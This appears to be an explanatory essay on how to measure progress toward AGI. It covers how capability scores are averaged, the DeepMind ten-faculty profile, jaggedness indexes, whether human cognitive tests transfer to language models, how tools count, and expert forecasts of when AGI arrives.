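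The treatment of zeros matters more. Fourati replaces each zero with 0.000001, or 0.0001%, to keep it from reducing half of the range to zero. With the published scores, this floor gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 15% and a combined score of 23%. A floor of 1% would raise these to 39% and 36%. A handful of memory tests cannot distinguish an ability of 0.0001% from one of 1%, so the figure of 24% is much less precise than it looks.

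Fourati also argues that the measure is realistic because its result is close to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 18% and 10% for two versions. This is weak support because the measure and the puzzle scores describe different things. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on those puzzles less than a year later, but that doesn't show that its abilities, including lasting memory, were 92.5% of the way to a balanced human level.

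The division into domains also affects the result. If the three memory domains, out of ten in total, counted as one with a score of 8/30 = 27%, GPT-5's ordinary average over the resulting eight domains would rise to 65%. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides the mind into 14 domains, five of which concern emotion, other people's minds, social interaction, culture and morality. Equal weights would give those five more than a third of the total, while Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, only two points in 100.

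No averaging rule is right for every purpose. The memory storage score matters to an employer who needs an assistant to remember corrections, but not to one who needs a translator. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would still be severely limited. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

### Google DeepMind's plan for a profile

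In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more rigorous way to produce one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, say that earlier efforts fail to cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework has ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
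- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they do not count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Without speed, GPT-5's score in the earlier paper would rise from 57% to 60%.

This framework splits programming across several faculties, with understanding code under perception, writing it under generation, and knowledge about coding under memory. A profile with one score per faculty would therefore not show how good a system is at programming.

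To build a profile, researchers would give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and pass an outside audit. A large sample of adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The system's score for a faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms, so a system that outperforms 70% of them is at the 70th percentile.

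Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This standard is higher than it seems, because most people would be below the median in at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, only one person in 11 would do so. A system could fall below the median in one or two faculties and still have a stronger profile than most people.

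The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest to get the missing tests written. The contest, held on the data-science competition website Kaggle, offered $200,000 in prizes and covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

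One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a metacognition test, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' company, Eros Innovation. GAUGE measures whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. The researchers tried it on eight models. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly (2026) announced another test and contest on 24 November 2026, with 544 prompts that measure reliability.

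Neither test covers all ten faculties, and nobody appears to have published a complete profile of a 2026 model by late November. The nearest equivalent with human scores is AwarenessBench, which includes no model newer than 2025. Li and colleagues also tested 13 of its abilities in people. The top model score was higher than the scores of all three human groups on nine of these abilities, but the median model did better than people on only one. The top scores may come from different models, so they don't show that any one model did better than people on all nine.

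### A number for unevenness

Two systems with the same average can have very different profiles. Morris and colleagues therefore propose reporting a jaggedness index, J, alongside the average. J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across tasks. Each z-score measures how far the model is from the human average on one task and is capped at a limit such as 3.

In the earlier two-task example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles. The mean is 0.49, and each score is about 1.5 away from it, so J is about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which gives a mean of 1.38 and a J of 0.91. By these measures, the newer model was both more capable and more even.

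A low index doesn't mean that a system is good, since one that scored two deviations below the human average on every task would have a J of zero. The cap can also hide extreme strengths. Suppose a model is eight deviations above the human average in programming and two above it in everyday reasoning. Its J would be 3 without a cap, but a cap of 3 would lower the programming result to 3 and J to 0.5, making the model look almost smooth despite the large gap. Morris and colleagues need some limit, because tasks that people can barely do would otherwise dominate the index, though they also suggest a method based on medians. Publishing the uncapped results would avoid the problem.

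Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of profile that developers could publish. The first lists cognitive abilities, the second lists practical skills such as writing and coding, and the third lists the tasks people use a system for. The second is best for comparing programming with other work, because programming has its own score there. They add that users' experience may differ from the measured profile, for instance because users don't know how to phrase requests or because the test tasks are unlike theirs. So far they have published only a method and an illustration, and leave the measurement of real models to future research.

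### Evidence for one general ability

If a single general ability explained most of what models can do, separate scores might add little. Models that score higher on one benchmark do tend to score higher on others, and in one small study a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on this pattern. It estimates an ability level for each model and a difficulty level for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores, so it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

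Such an index is useful for tracking progress, but it cannot show whether a model is equally good at everything, because correlations do not depend on how high the scores are. If three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on programming, and 15%, 20% and 25% on picture puzzles, the correlation is perfect. It would still be perfect if every puzzle score were 70 points higher.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 tasks that psychologists use with people. The models' scores shared two underlying dimensions, and the stronger one was closely tied to model size. But larger models did not consistently behave more like people. Models can therefore improve overall while the differences between their abilities and a person's largely remain.

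The same experiment also raises a problem for profiles. Hou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five conventional groups, including working memory and metacognition, then tried to predict a model's score on one task from its general level and its scores on other tasks in the same group. The conventional groups did not reliably improve the predictions compared with random groups of the same size. If this holds for other models, the average of several "working memory" tests may not describe any one ability. Such a profile could still list what the model did well and badly, but its labels would be a poor guide to how the model would do on a new task.

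### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

A test can measure one ability in people and something else in a model. A person repeating a list of digits has to remember them after they are gone. In the version Hou and colleagues used, the digits stayed in the model's context, so the model could read them again. The models repeated nine-digit lists with 75% accuracy, compared with 33% for people. When the task was to reverse a three-digit list, the models scored 61% and people 96%. An examiner can safely expect a person who repeats nine digits to be able to reverse three, but would often be wrong to expect the same of these models.

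The Stroop test changes in a similar way when it is converted to text. In the original, people see the word "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink colour, which requires them to suppress the habit of reading. The text version replaces the ink with a written label, so the model has to choose between two words. When the word and the label disagreed, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. However, the models' errors may have come from misidentifying which word to report rather than from failing to suppress a habit.

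These results apply mainly to models that answer immediately, because only three of the 54 models reasoned before answering. All 54 had at most 141 billion weights. One task required the model to say whether a letter matched the one two places earlier. The three reasoning models were the only ones that separated true matches from misleading near-matches better than people did. Leading commercial models also reason, so they might make fewer of these mistakes.

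The choice of people to compare a model with matters as much as the choice of test, especially for programming. Most adults have never learned to program. If 95% of a representative sample could not write a working program, any model that wrote a simple one would be at about the 95th percentile or above. The same model might be at the 50th percentile on everyday questions, which nearly everybody practises. Part of that gap would reflect what people happen to learn, not how well the model reasons. Comparing the model with professional programmers would give a more informative programming score, but the two parts of the profile would then use different groups of people. It is probably fairest to report the programming score against both groups.

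The choice of whether to count a system's tools can determine the result by itself. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies increasingly sell models and tools together and may not let outsiders separate them. They recognise that including tools can change what a test measures. A history test is a poor measure of a system's memory if the system can look up every answer. They say the people being compared with the system should at least have the same tools.

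Hendrycks and colleagues treat many of these aids as workarounds that hide a weakness, such as very long contexts in place of lasting memory and searches of stored documents in place of reliable recall. By their standard, an assistant that reads Monday's correction in its own notes on Friday has not stored it in lasting memory. If notes counted and earned GPT-5 half marks for storage, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 57% without any change to the model.

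Both approaches are legitimate. A company deciding whether to use the assistant needs to know whether it will follow the rule on Friday, and has little reason to care where the rule is stored. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can learn needs to test it without the notes. Publishing both results would also show how much of the system's ability depends on its tools.

### The gap in years

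Forecasts avoid the problem of choosing weights, but they depend just as much on the definition of the goal. If a survey counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed nearly every professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a system that did so in all but one occupation would not qualify. The forecast would therefore depend on the ability that improves most slowly, much as the strictest averaging rules depend on the lowest score.

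A forecast is also easy to misread when its date depends on a condition. Suppose an expert sees an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. The expert's overall estimate for AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not 50%.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, because of obstacles such as made-up facts and continual learning. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that AGI was five to eight years away. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested the end of the decade, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks it may come sooner. Hassabis named uneven ability, long-term planning and continual learning as remaining obstacles, and described today's models as "kind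 of frozen" once released. He also expects AGI to show true creativity, including asking good scientific questions. Neither ten-part profile scores this as a separate ability.

These executives know unreleased systems better than most forecasters do, but they also raise money and recruit staff on the promise of rapid progress. Their dates may differ partly because they mean different things by AGI. OpenAI defines it by economically valuable work, whereas Hassabis looks for creativity.

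All these forecasts predate Astra's September results in mathematics and unfamiliar games. A forecaster surprised by those results should probably expect AGI sooner, though not by as much as the benchmark scores alone would suggest. The fastest gains have mostly come on tasks that a computer can check, whereas a broad definition of AGI also covers work where success depends on a client's judgement or on months of experience with the same colleagues.
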